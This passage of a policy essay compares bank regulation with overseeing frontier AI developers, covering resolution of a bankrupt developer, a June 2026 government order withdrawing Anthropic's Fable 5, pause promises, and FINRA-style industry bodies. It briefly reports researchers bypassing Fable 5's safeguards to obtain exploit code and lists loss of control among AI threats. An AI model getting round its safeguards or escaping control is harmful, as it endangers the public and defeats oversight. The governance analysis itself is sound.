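Both descriptions fit, because one is about the result and the other is about the plan. The bonds absorbed losses, which supports the post-2008 rules. But the rescue depended on a rival that was healthy, large and willing, and it combined the two into one even bigger bank. The state also risked billions of francs, though it never had to pay. Shareholders got 3 billion francs while the holders of the cancelled bonds got nothing, the reverse of the usual order.

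Zhang gives two reasons why authorities avoid using their own plans. A plan covers one firm, so it does little to calm people who are worried about every bank. And officials won't try an untested tool during a run, especially when they can't tell whether only one bank is in trouble. He would extend the rules to somewhat smaller banks so that regulators could practise on less frightening cases. That should make officials less nervous about using the plans, but it would do less about an industry-wide panic, because each plan would still cover only one firm.

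### When an AI developer goes bankrupt

People use "failure" for two different problems in AI. A developer might run out of money while hospitals, banks and government offices depend on its models, or a solvent developer might have a model that somebody needs to stop.

Bank resolution is a good guide to handling an AI developer's bankruptcy, which may even be easier than handling a bank's failure. An AI developer's customers can leave, but they have no deposits to withdraw. The service is also fairly cheap to keep running. By the Tom's Hardware estimate mentioned earlier, Anthropic spent at most $3 billion on computing for its customers in the first half of 2026 and received $16.3 billion in revenue from them. If a company like that went bankrupt because it had promised to buy too much computing power, an administrator could stop training new models and use customers' fees to keep the existing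 ones running.

The losses would then fall on shareholders, lenders and the suppliers whose contracts the administrator cancelled. Some of those suppliers have large debts, so the government would still have to watch for contagion. But an ordinary bankruptcy court might be able to handle the developer's bankruptcy, as the sponsors of the House resolution against AI bailouts want.

However, a court that tries to recover as much money as possible could create a new danger. One of the developer's most valuable assets would be its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, without which no one can run it. The highest bidder might be careless with them or want to remove the safeguards. Thieves might get them first if the administrator had laid off the security staff to save money. A living will for an AI developer should therefore specify who would guard the weights and watch for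 misuse, and who could buy the models.

### When a solvent developer has a dangerous model

Bank resolution is much less useful if the model itself is the problem. It keeps a service running under new owners, but officials would need to stop this one. Converting debt into shares would not change the model. A rule based on capital might not apply, since the developer could have more than $100 billion in the bank.

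To shut down a dangerous model, officials would need the legal power to order it, a way to reach every running copy, and an alternative for users. Mehta proposes that separate expert teams prepare for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. The teams would be independent of the developers whose reports they handled. Each would keep a written playbook of immediate steps, such as cutting a model off from networks or revoking people's access to it. The worst cases would go to the US National Security Council.

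US law also generally requires regulators to close a bank soon after its capital falls below 2% of its assets. There is no comparable threshold for acting against an AI model, as a case in June 2026 showed.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only trusted organisations working on defensive cybersecurity could use it. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either version, even if they lived in the United States or worked for the company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for every customer.

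The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It tested eight other models, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration.

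If that is right, the order removed very little danger, because the other models stayed available. The claim comes from a company that had just lost its best product, but ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports nothing from the government that contradicts it. ITPro quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks".

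The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks harmless requests more often. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order.

The order showed that a government can get a model withdrawn quickly, but officials improvised the method, much as regulators did with the banks in 2023. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, but the order led to a general shutdown because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart. As Anthropic described it, the order didn't prevent the company's American employees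 from running the models internally, which is the kind of use that worries Mehta most.

Anthropic afterwards proposed a scale for judging such discoveries, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique for bypassing safeguards on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
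- how easily other people could find it.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first point if weaker models really could do the same things. A shared scale would help officials decide when to act, but developers have an interest in a high threshold for shutdown. Anthropic and OpenAI also want the government to replace case-by-case decisions with a fixed review process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

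### What the users did

Most Fable 5 users whose behaviour has been measured switched to another model when it was withdrawn. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined the public pull requests (proposals to add code to a project) of 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. In those three days, 82.3% of the pull requests named Fable 5 as the model that had helped. During the withdrawal, 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% on a standard coding test, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

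The switch made little visible difference to their work. They averaged 5.0 pull requests a day during the withdrawal, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out. Hua also checked what share were merged into a project within a week, comparing them with those of 8,908 developers who had stayed on Opus 4.8. The share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3.

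Hua's main measure has a weakness. Projects accepted more than 90% of these developers' pull requests even before Fable 5 existed, and in a sample she examined, the developers had approved 95% of the accepted changes themselves. A better model therefore had little room to raise the acceptance rate. But the share accepted within an hour, which started at about three-quarters, didn't change either.

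When Fable 5 came back, the group named it in only 26.9% of its pull requests. Some developers may have decided they didn't need it. Others may have been put off because Anthropic limited how much of their weekly allowance subscribers could use on Fable 5 and charged extra for it after July 7.

The precautionary withdrawal did little harm to these users. After only three days, hardly anyone could have built a business around Fable 5, though National Law Review warned that companies with the model inside their own software could face interruptions, especially if their systems automatically adopted the latest version. Officials therefore have a reason to stop a doubtful model early, while few people rely on it, because a model that hospitals had used for two years would be much harder to remove.

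The developers also switched to another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had gone bankrupt, or a hidden fault had affected all its models, Opus 4.8 might have become unavailable along with Fable 5. The redundancy rules discussed earlier are meant for that situation, which the June withdrawal didn't test.

### Promises to pause

Regulators can close a bank against its managers' wishes. Outside unusual cases like the June order, AI developers still decide whether to stop their own models, so some have published promises about when they would.

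In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced that commitment with published safety goals and reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. Version 3.1, from April, states that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, according to the list of changes in Anthropic (2026). This statement doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, since any company is free to pause its own work.

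Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument has some merit, because a pause by a careful developer could let a careless one take the lead. But competitors were racing in 2023 too. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that some observers now consider all such promises from developers worthless.

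Like a government's promise never to rescue a bank, this one became more expensive to keep as the moment to keep it came closer.

Even so, nine months later, on November 30, 2026, Anthropic postponed the general release of its next frontier model by six weeks to work on safety and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if he wasn't satisfied by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). In an essay the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanted developers to slow down, and he proposed legislation to set speed limits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

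*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. This is evidence against the fear that investors will punish any delay for safety. But postponing an unsold product costs much less than withdrawing one that customers pay for, and a company can still use a model itself while delaying its general release.

### Published weights

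The June order worked because Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. But some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and no government can recall every copy that people around the world have saved. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has generally published the weights of its Kimi models, and Kimi K2.7 was one of the eight models that Anthropic said could reproduce the Amazon exploit.

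Officials could still ask cloud companies not to host a dangerous model, which would make large-scale use harder but wouldn't stop somebody who had their own hardware. The same would be true if a thief copied a private model's weights. The last good moment to stop a model with published weights is before publication, when there is the least evidence about what people will do with it.

### No lender of last resort

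A central bank can end a run on a solvent bank because it can create the money the bank is short of. Governments could offer somewhat similar help to the customers of a bankrupt AI developer by keeping spare computing power and lending it to whoever took over the models. The supply would be limited, because governments can't create chips the way a central bank creates money.

There isn't even a rough equivalent for a dangerous model. If a model helped someone release a virus or break into power stations, people would need vaccines, repaired equipment and experts who understood the attack. A government can pay for all of these, but it can't have them ready by Monday morning, and some harm would be permanent by then.

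A bank run also depends partly on what people believe, so central banks can help stop one by reassuring people. The Swiss guarantees cost taxpayers nothing largely because they convinced people that Credit Suisse's obligations were safe. Emergency planners lack this advantage with a virus, which spreads at the same speed whether or not people believe the government.

Mehta's emergency teams come closest to filling the gap, though they would work more like a fire brigade than a central bank. They could limit the damage by arriving quickly with a plan, but any vaccines, spare equipment or computing power they needed would have to be set aside in advance.

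## Who would supervise AI developers

An emergency team can't act on a dangerous model until somebody reports it, and the developer usually knows far more about it than anyone outside. Financial regulators have the same disadvantage. They have dealt with it by placing government examiners inside banks, letting a council single out important firms, and making stockbrokers join an industry body that polices them.

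### Examiners inside the bank

Government examiners work inside the largest US banks year-round. They read internal reports, question staff and give the bank a list of problems to fix, known as matters requiring attention. If the bank ignores the list, its supervisor can fine it, restrict its business or remove its executives.

Some examiners lost part of this power on November 2, 2026, under a new rule from the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026) explains that an examiner can now put a problem on the list only if the bank broke a banking law or acted imprudently in a way that could cause material financial harm to the bank or the deposit insurance fund. The bank doesn't have to correct lesser weaknesses. The definition of harm covers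 every part of a bank's usual rating except the quality of its management, according to Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency*.

An AI supervisor could not use this definition, because a rich developer that guarded a dangerous model carelessly might suffer no financial harm. The law would have to define harm by what could happen to outsiders.

Examiners can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. They had given Silicon Valley Bank many warnings that it still had not dealt with when it collapsed in 2023.

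A supervisor's funding also affects its independence. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator depended on Congress for its budget, and Congress used this to pressure it. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings institutions, was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, and some of those firms could choose a different regulator. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. The agency also supervised AIG, because AIG owned a small savings bank. Congress abolished the agency after the crisis. Fees work better when firms have to pay them and can't switch to a more lenient supervisor.

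Dario Amodei's proposal for AI comes closest to this approach, though he compares it to aviation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants a federal agency that could block the release of AI models from its first day.

### A council that picks firms

The Financial Stability Oversight Council can place nonbank financial companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The council is small because the Federal Reserve would do the supervising. It approved a budget of $9.3 million for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

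In 2013 and 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council put AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife on its list of systemically important nonbank financial companies, but by the end of 2018 the list was empty. GE Capital got off the list by selling most of its business, which was arguably the result regulators wanted. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation, partly because the council had not considered the costs.

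In March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose guidance that would make designation harder. The council would first try to deal with risky activities across the whole market, and would designate a firm only if that failed. The MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026) reports that the council would also have to estimate how likely the firm was to get into trouble, show that the benefits of designation justified the costs, and give the firm time to fix the problem. ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026) describes this as a retreat from guidance the council issued in 2023.

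The council does not appear to have adopted the proposed guidance yet. It was still working toward a final version on July 15, according to EIN Presswire's *READOUT* (2026). The account of its September 29 meeting mentions votes on the budget and the minutes, but not on the guidance.

The council can designate only financial companies, so Congress would have to create a similar power over AI developers to establish Mehta's tier of systemically important AI institutions. The tests in the March proposal would work poorly for that tier. Nobody can estimate the probability of a first AI catastrophe the way an analyst estimates an insurer's probability of default, and an opportunity to fix the problem is useful only if there is enough time to do so.

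### The company, the model or the activity

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), argues that the law should mainly cover AI companies rather than the models they build. Its example of regulating models is SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Shortly after the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which got better results by using more computing power on each answer. The bill almost certainly would not have covered a smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at maths and coding.

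Training computation is also hard to count. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, the law would have to specify whether the repeated steps count twice. It would also have to specify whether it covers a new model that falls below the threshold but uses a more efficient design that a model above the threshold helped to discover. A legislature could settle these questions, but it would have to keep revising its answers. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would be worse in one way, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

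Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law instead covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic spends that much in about a month, according to the estimate of its computing costs given earlier. A covered developer would have to manage risks that no test of a single model can detect, such as employees who might sabotage its safety systems or thieves who might steal a training method. Two of its models might also be more dangerous together, for instance if one was good at acting on its own and the other could provide a lot of information about pathogens.

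Proponents of this model compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. A pill usually doesn't become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. But a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky, and a failure in a developer's procedures can do the same to an AI service that the developer keeps changing.

Spending is also an imperfect measure, because someone who steals a model or copies a rival's methods can get a dangerous system for much less than $1 billion. But the list of companies that spend billions on AI changes more slowly than training methods do.

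The oversight council is moving in the opposite direction, which is reasonable in finance. A rule requiring collateral from anyone who sold credit default swaps would have applied to AIG whatever kind of company it was. The choice matters less in AI because only five to ten US companies are at the frontier, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count, so a rule for frontier training and a rule for frontier companies would cover nearly the same firms. Contractors are the exception. Irregular, the small company whose mistake led to breaches by four developers' models, would never meet a $1 billion spending test, but a rule for everyone who tests models' hacking abilities would have covered it. Lawmakers could use a spending test for developers' general duties and add rules for a few dangerous activities, whoever carries them out.

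### How brokers police one another

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues for supervising AI developers the way the US supervises stockbrokers. Stockbrokers answer to an industry body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokerage firms must belong to FINRA to trade securities for customers, and more than 3,000 do. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine them, suspend them or ban them for life. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

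FINRA can change its rules quickly. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Industry fees fund FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

FINRA and its predecessor have also missed serious misconduct. In 1994, economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market rarely quoted prices for many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. By skipping those prices, the dealers kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. A customer who bought and sold 1,000 shares would lose $250 to a 25-cent gap, compared with $125 to a gap of one-eighth of a dollar. The body responsible for policing the dealers also owned the market. The SEC responded by requiring more varied boards that included members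 of the public. Later, Bernie Madoff ran an enormous fraud while his brokerage was a member, and FINRA set up a whistleblower office after the fraud came to light.

### A FINRA for AI

Thomas wants Congress to create a new agency for AI and require every frontier developer to join an industry body under it. The Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association that includes every major developer except xAI, would become that body. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological knowledge, its developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. If the developer released the model without running them, the forum could fine the company and suspend the model, and the agency could go to court if the forum did nothing.

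His main argument is that compulsory tests would stop the race from putting careful developers at a disadvantage. A body set up by law could also let rivals agree on standards without breaking antitrust law. In a note on the article, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, he acknowledges that he has not yet worked out many of the details.

The idea got much more attention in July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a version of it. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he expects AI to match all the brain's abilities within a few years. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that developers would give new models to a standards body 30 days before release. Benchmarks would determine which models counted as frontier models, and startups and universities with weaker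 models would be exempt. Joining would be voluntary at first. SiliconANGLE reports that once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

Hassabis wants the leading developers to fund his proposed AI watchdog, and its board to include representatives of the open-source community and independent experts. The watchdog could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

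Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The new regulator would report to the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate work to self-regulatory bodies, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). The SEC is still an odd choice to oversee tests for biological weapons. The plan didn't settle how the regulator would be funded, what tests it would run or what exactly the SEC would do.

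In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider this a reasonable kind of institution but think its success depends on such details. Developers now decide what outside testers may see, so the law would have to guarantee access. The body would have to compete with developers for scientists. Its one-off tests could soon be out of date. Its files would also attract spies, because they would describe weaknesses in unreleased models from every leading developer. FINRA has never had to protect a finding that was itself a national security secret.

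The work of supervision would be divided to reduce conflicts of interest. People with no industry funding would define what counts as safe, developers would pay for shared testing equipment, and a separate group would do the evaluations. This would protect the safety standard better than the independent board seats in Hassabis's plan, because a developer couldn't threaten to stop paying the people who wrote the standard.

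Reviewing models before release still would not govern how developers run their own tests, and the attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was running such tests. Hassabis's plan includes internal security and staff vetting, but only as practices that developers would be "encouraged" to adopt. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach deals with this problem better.

By December 2026 the FINRA-style regulator was still only an idea. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had praised Hassabis's proposal. But *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump announces 'Super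 Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Bessent among the force's members, so the Treasury plan has a supporter on it.

Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century, while AI has no comparable body of law. Thomas thinks Congress can set up the institution and let it work out the technical rules. He is probably right about test procedures, which change too fast for legislation. But the companies creating the risk shouldn't decide how much risk to the public is acceptable.

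### What governments can compel now

The measures governments have adopted are much weaker. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Several bills in Congress would require audits or create a way to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by November (Tam, *United States*). Some states have gone further.

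| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What it can make a developer do |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | In effect since September | Nothing |
| California's transparency law | In force since January | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents |
| Illinois audit law | Audits begin in 2028 | Hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance |
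| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal | Nothing at first, then pass a test before US release |
| Thomas's industry body | Proposal | Obey its rules, pay fines or suspend a model |

California will also soon start approving private organisations to verify AI risks. Thomas describes the April version of a bill for this purpose, SB 813. Developers could choose whether to have their systems verified, and would get some protection from lawsuits if they did. That might attract careful companies, but reckless ones could opt out.

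The Illinois law is the strongest measure adopted so far, because it lets someone other than the developer check the developer's claims. But a compliance audit can establish only that a company followed its rules, which may be inadequate. As described by Tam and by Ramzanali and Lenhart, none of the state laws gives officials a quick way to stop a dangerous model. The federal government still depends on improvised tools for that, such as the export controls it used against Fable 5.

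The accord might matter indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If all six companies hire outside auditors, a seventh that doesn't might find it harder to convince a court after an accident that it took reasonable care. The added risk of liability would do little to deter a developer that couldn't pay the damages.

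### When developers shape the rules

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the firms it regulates. It can happen without bribery, because the regulator may depend on the firms for money, information or staff, and its officials may hope to work for them later. The ties were even closer in the Nasdaq case, where the dealers belonged to the organisation that was supposed to police them.

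There are already some warning signs in AI. In August the White House met the leading developers to review a framework for vetting frontier models. Forlini (2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. Smaller developers complained, according to Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Anthropic, which has often called for regulation, privately gave lawmakers a draft bill that later leaked. Ramzanali and Lenhart say it would have overridden state laws on incident reporting and let developers pay the people who evaluated their models. Critics also thought its standard for blocking a dangerous model was too high for anyone ever to use. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

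Thomas replies that every kind of regulation faces this danger. Technology companies already lobby in private, whereas his industry body would have to propose its rules in public. He also thinks a small membership would help, because a dozen AI developers would be too few for anyone to hide among, as Madoff did among thousands of brokers.

A small membership would cause problems, though. If twelve developers each had a seat on the board, as Thomas proposes, it would take 13 independent directors to outvote them. If the body cost as much as FINRA, the twelve would pay an average of about $108 million a year each, which is less than a day of Anthropic's recent revenue. But membership and fees would have to be compulsory, because the body would lose a twelfth of its budget if one developer left. FINRA would lose very little if a typical member left.

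FINRA's record gives some reason to doubt that these protections are enough. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, which finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC oversight. The SEC has reviewed the arrangement several times and concluded that its expertise and flexibility are worth the risk of capture. But customers can get their money back after a broker cheats them, so the SEC can tolerate more mistakes than an AI regulator could.

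### When the state abuses its power

A regulator strong enough to resist the developers could also use its power against them for the wrong reasons. The president could hold up a release to punish a company for its politics or to help a rival, or demand a model that praised the government. Banks have similarly complained that examiners used vague standards to raise concerns unrelated to a bank's finances. The new US rule on examiners is partly a response to complaints that this led banks to drop certain customers.

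In June, the White House stopped Fable 5 and reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI and Fable 5's developer both called the government's demands excessive. The restrictions ended within weeks through private negotiations, so outsiders could not easily judge whether the government had treated the companies fairly. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who argue that such "presidential regulation" is less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation.

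The danger is plausible. In October, Arnold & Porter reports, Trump wrote that the White House considers anyone who uses the words "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". He announced no penalty, but a company that needed his officials' permission to release its main product might adopt his preferred term.

An independent industry body makes it harder for a president to interfere, but gives developers more influence. Putting a government agency firmly in charge does the reverse. US constitutional law requires some agency control, since a private body can't have the final say over binding rules. FINRA's system of appeals would help with both problems, especially if the AI regulator also had to publish its reasons for blocking or approving a model, though it could keep dangerous technical details secret. An emergency order would have to take effect before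 any appeal, so the law could make it expire after a few weeks unless a court extended it.

### Developers outside the rules

Strict rules for some firms can push business to firms that those rules don't cover. Before 2008, business moved to securities firms and money market funds, which did many of the things that banks do but weren't subject to banks' capital rules and didn't have their access to emergency loans. Such firms are known as shadow banks, and regulators call the boundary of their authority the perimeter.

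Suppose five regulated developers and one unregulated developer each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and their risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 11.4%. New rules then halve the risk at each of the five regulated developers.

| What happens to the sixth developer | Its risk | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2% | 6.8% |
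| It attracts customers and money, and takes more risks | 6% | 10.6% |
| It takes still more risks | 7% | 11.6% |

In the last row, rules that made five developers twice as safe have left the public slightly worse off. The sixth developer's risk would have to more than triple to cancel out the benefit, so this isn't a reason to have no rules. But a regulator should watch where customers and investors go after it tightens its standards.

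Hassabis's plan would cover a foreign developer that wanted to offer a frontier model in the United States. Published weights are harder to control, because a regulator could stop American cloud companies from hosting an untested model but couldn't stop people from downloading a copy abroad and running it themselves. The week Hassabis published his plan, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which Eastland and Cook describe as a rival to more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, blamed this on America's habit of "tying itself in knots", including calls for government approval of models.

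Sacks is right that a rule binding only American developers gives others time to catch up. But Chinese competition doesn't make American models less dangerous, so the United States would still reduce one large source of risk by regulating its own developers, especially if they remain ahead and reach new dangerous abilities first.

The definition of a frontier model could create another gap if older models became exempt whenever better ones came out. Hacker and colleagues found this gap in the EU's AI Act. Hassabis's exemption for startups makes sense while their models are harmless, but it should depend on what a model can do, not on how far it is behind the leaders.

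### Standards without an international regulator

Banking has no world regulator. The Basel Committee's standards are not legally binding and take effect only when a country writes them into its own rules. Countries outside the committee often adopt them too, partly because foreign lenders and regulators trust banks that follow them. An international AI body could work the same way, with countries accepting one another's test results and refusing models that have not passed. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the EU, British, South Korean or Japanese governments would want to take their standards from a body funded by American companies, so a committee of governments might be easier to accept.

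The Basel system also shows how slowly voluntary agreement works, since some members still haven't applied all the standards the committee completed in 2017. Banks can exploit these delays by moving business to places with looser rules, which gives each government a reason to wait for the others. Governments that see AI as a race for power have an even stronger reason to wait.

Partial adoption is also less useful for AI rules than for bank rules. A country that makes its banks hold more capital gets much of the benefit at home, because they are less likely to need rescuing. Regulating its own AI developers doesn't protect it in the same way from an epidemic that someone starts with a model from a country that hasn't adopted the rules.

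## Harm that cannot be undone

Bank supervisors expect some banks to fail. For banks that use their own loan models, the Basel Committee's formula is designed to require enough capital to cover losses in all but about one year in a thousand. Among 1,000 banks that only just met this target, about one would run out of capital in an average year, and its rivals could take over its customers. A stricter target would make loans scarcer and more expensive, and most people would rather accept an occasional failure.

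The same target looks reckless if failure means everybody dies. A developer with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing everybody would have a 9.5% chance of doing so within a century. With five such developers whose risks were independent, the combined chance would be 39%.

### The argument from irreversibility

Someone who rejects the comparison with banks can put the objection this way.

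1. Bank regulation tolerates a small rate of failure.
2. It can afford to, because people can pay for the losses, rebuild the institutions and correct the rules.
3. After an irreversible AI catastrophe, nobody could do any of those things.
4. Therefore rules that tolerate a small rate of failure are unsafe for AI, however well they work for banks.

Bank regulators tolerate failures, but people can make good only some of the losses. The economy may never recover the output it lost after the 2008 financial crisis, and workers laid off in a recession can earn less for 15 years or more afterward.

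Some of the permanent harm is to health. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the employment records of Pennsylvania workers with death records. Among men who lost long-held jobs, the death rate in the following year was 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later it was still 10% to 15% higher. If that continued, the life expectancy of a man laid off at 40 would fall by 1 to 1.5 years. These layoffs took place in the 1970s and 1980s and had many causes, but a banking crisis can cause millions of layoffs.

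Bank regulation therefore already tolerates some deaths, as do the rules for cars, aircraft and medicines. But the United States could still respond after the 2008 financial crisis. Courts heard claims, the Treasury could borrow, and Congress passed new laws. The objection that some harm cannot be undone is strongest for a catastrophe that would destroy the ability to respond, which many AI catastrophes would not do.

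### Three grades of catastrophe

The economist Dean Baker describes some milder disasters in The National Memo's *The Big Whine*. An AI system might wipe out an insurer's records, leaving millions of people struggling to get their health care paid for, or take over a city's traffic lights and cause many high-speed crashes. Baker expects that lawsuits would bankrupt the developer responsible and that its competitors would probably go bankrupt too once investors saw the danger.

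He thinks such accidents are more likely than extinction. He admits he has very limited expertise in AI, but the ranking is plausible, since wrecking one company's records takes much less power than killing everyone. He also suspects that AI executives talk about extinction to impress investors and win protection from liability. Even if he is right about their motives, that would not make the risk any smaller.

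AI catastrophes fall roughly into three grades:

- a large but payable loss, such as Baker's lost insurance records;
- mass death with institutions surviving, as in the coronavirus pandemic, which killed millions of people but left governments, courts and banks working;
- extinction or permanent loss of control, which go together because even if everyone survived a loss of control, they could no longer change the rules.

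| Bank instrument or its AI counterpart | Large but payable loss | Mass death, institutions survive | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, reserves and insurance | Pay much of the bill and encourage care | Pay a small part of the bill | Pay nobody |
| Government rescue or compensation | Can cover the rest | Supports survivors | Impossible |
| Stress tests and evaluations | Reduce the risk, and regulators can fix mistakes | Reduce the risk, but a mistake may cost many lives | Reduce the risk, but a serious mistake is final |
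| Orderly closure or shutdown | Limits the loss | Limits deaths if it is fast enough | Works only before people lose control |
| Examiners who can stop a model | Useful | Useful | Useful only beforehand |
| New rules after a failure | Work as in banking | Work for the survivors | Impossible |

For losses that money can compensate, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends copying the US nuclear industry's layers of cover. Insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million, the operators together cover roughly the next $13 billion, and the government comes last. A government that promised its help in advance could demand security measures, disclosure or premiums in return. The US government has made a little money from the nuclear scheme.

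But the two private layers together would pay for only about a ninth of the damage from Hurricane Katrina, so the AI layers would have to be much larger to cover a disaster on that scale without taxpayers' money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that state-backed schemes can leave profits in private hands while the public bears the losses. Few scholars want the state to carry the whole cost, except where the state helped create the risk or directly benefits from it.

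### Rules that followed crises

Bank regulators have learned mostly from disasters. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, after the panic of 1907, and federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed. Central bankers set up the Basel Committee in 1974 after the collapse of Herstatt, a German bank, left foreign banks unpaid. The savings and loan crisis led to the 1991 law on closing weak banks early. The Dodd-Frank Act and Basel III followed the 2008 financial crisis.

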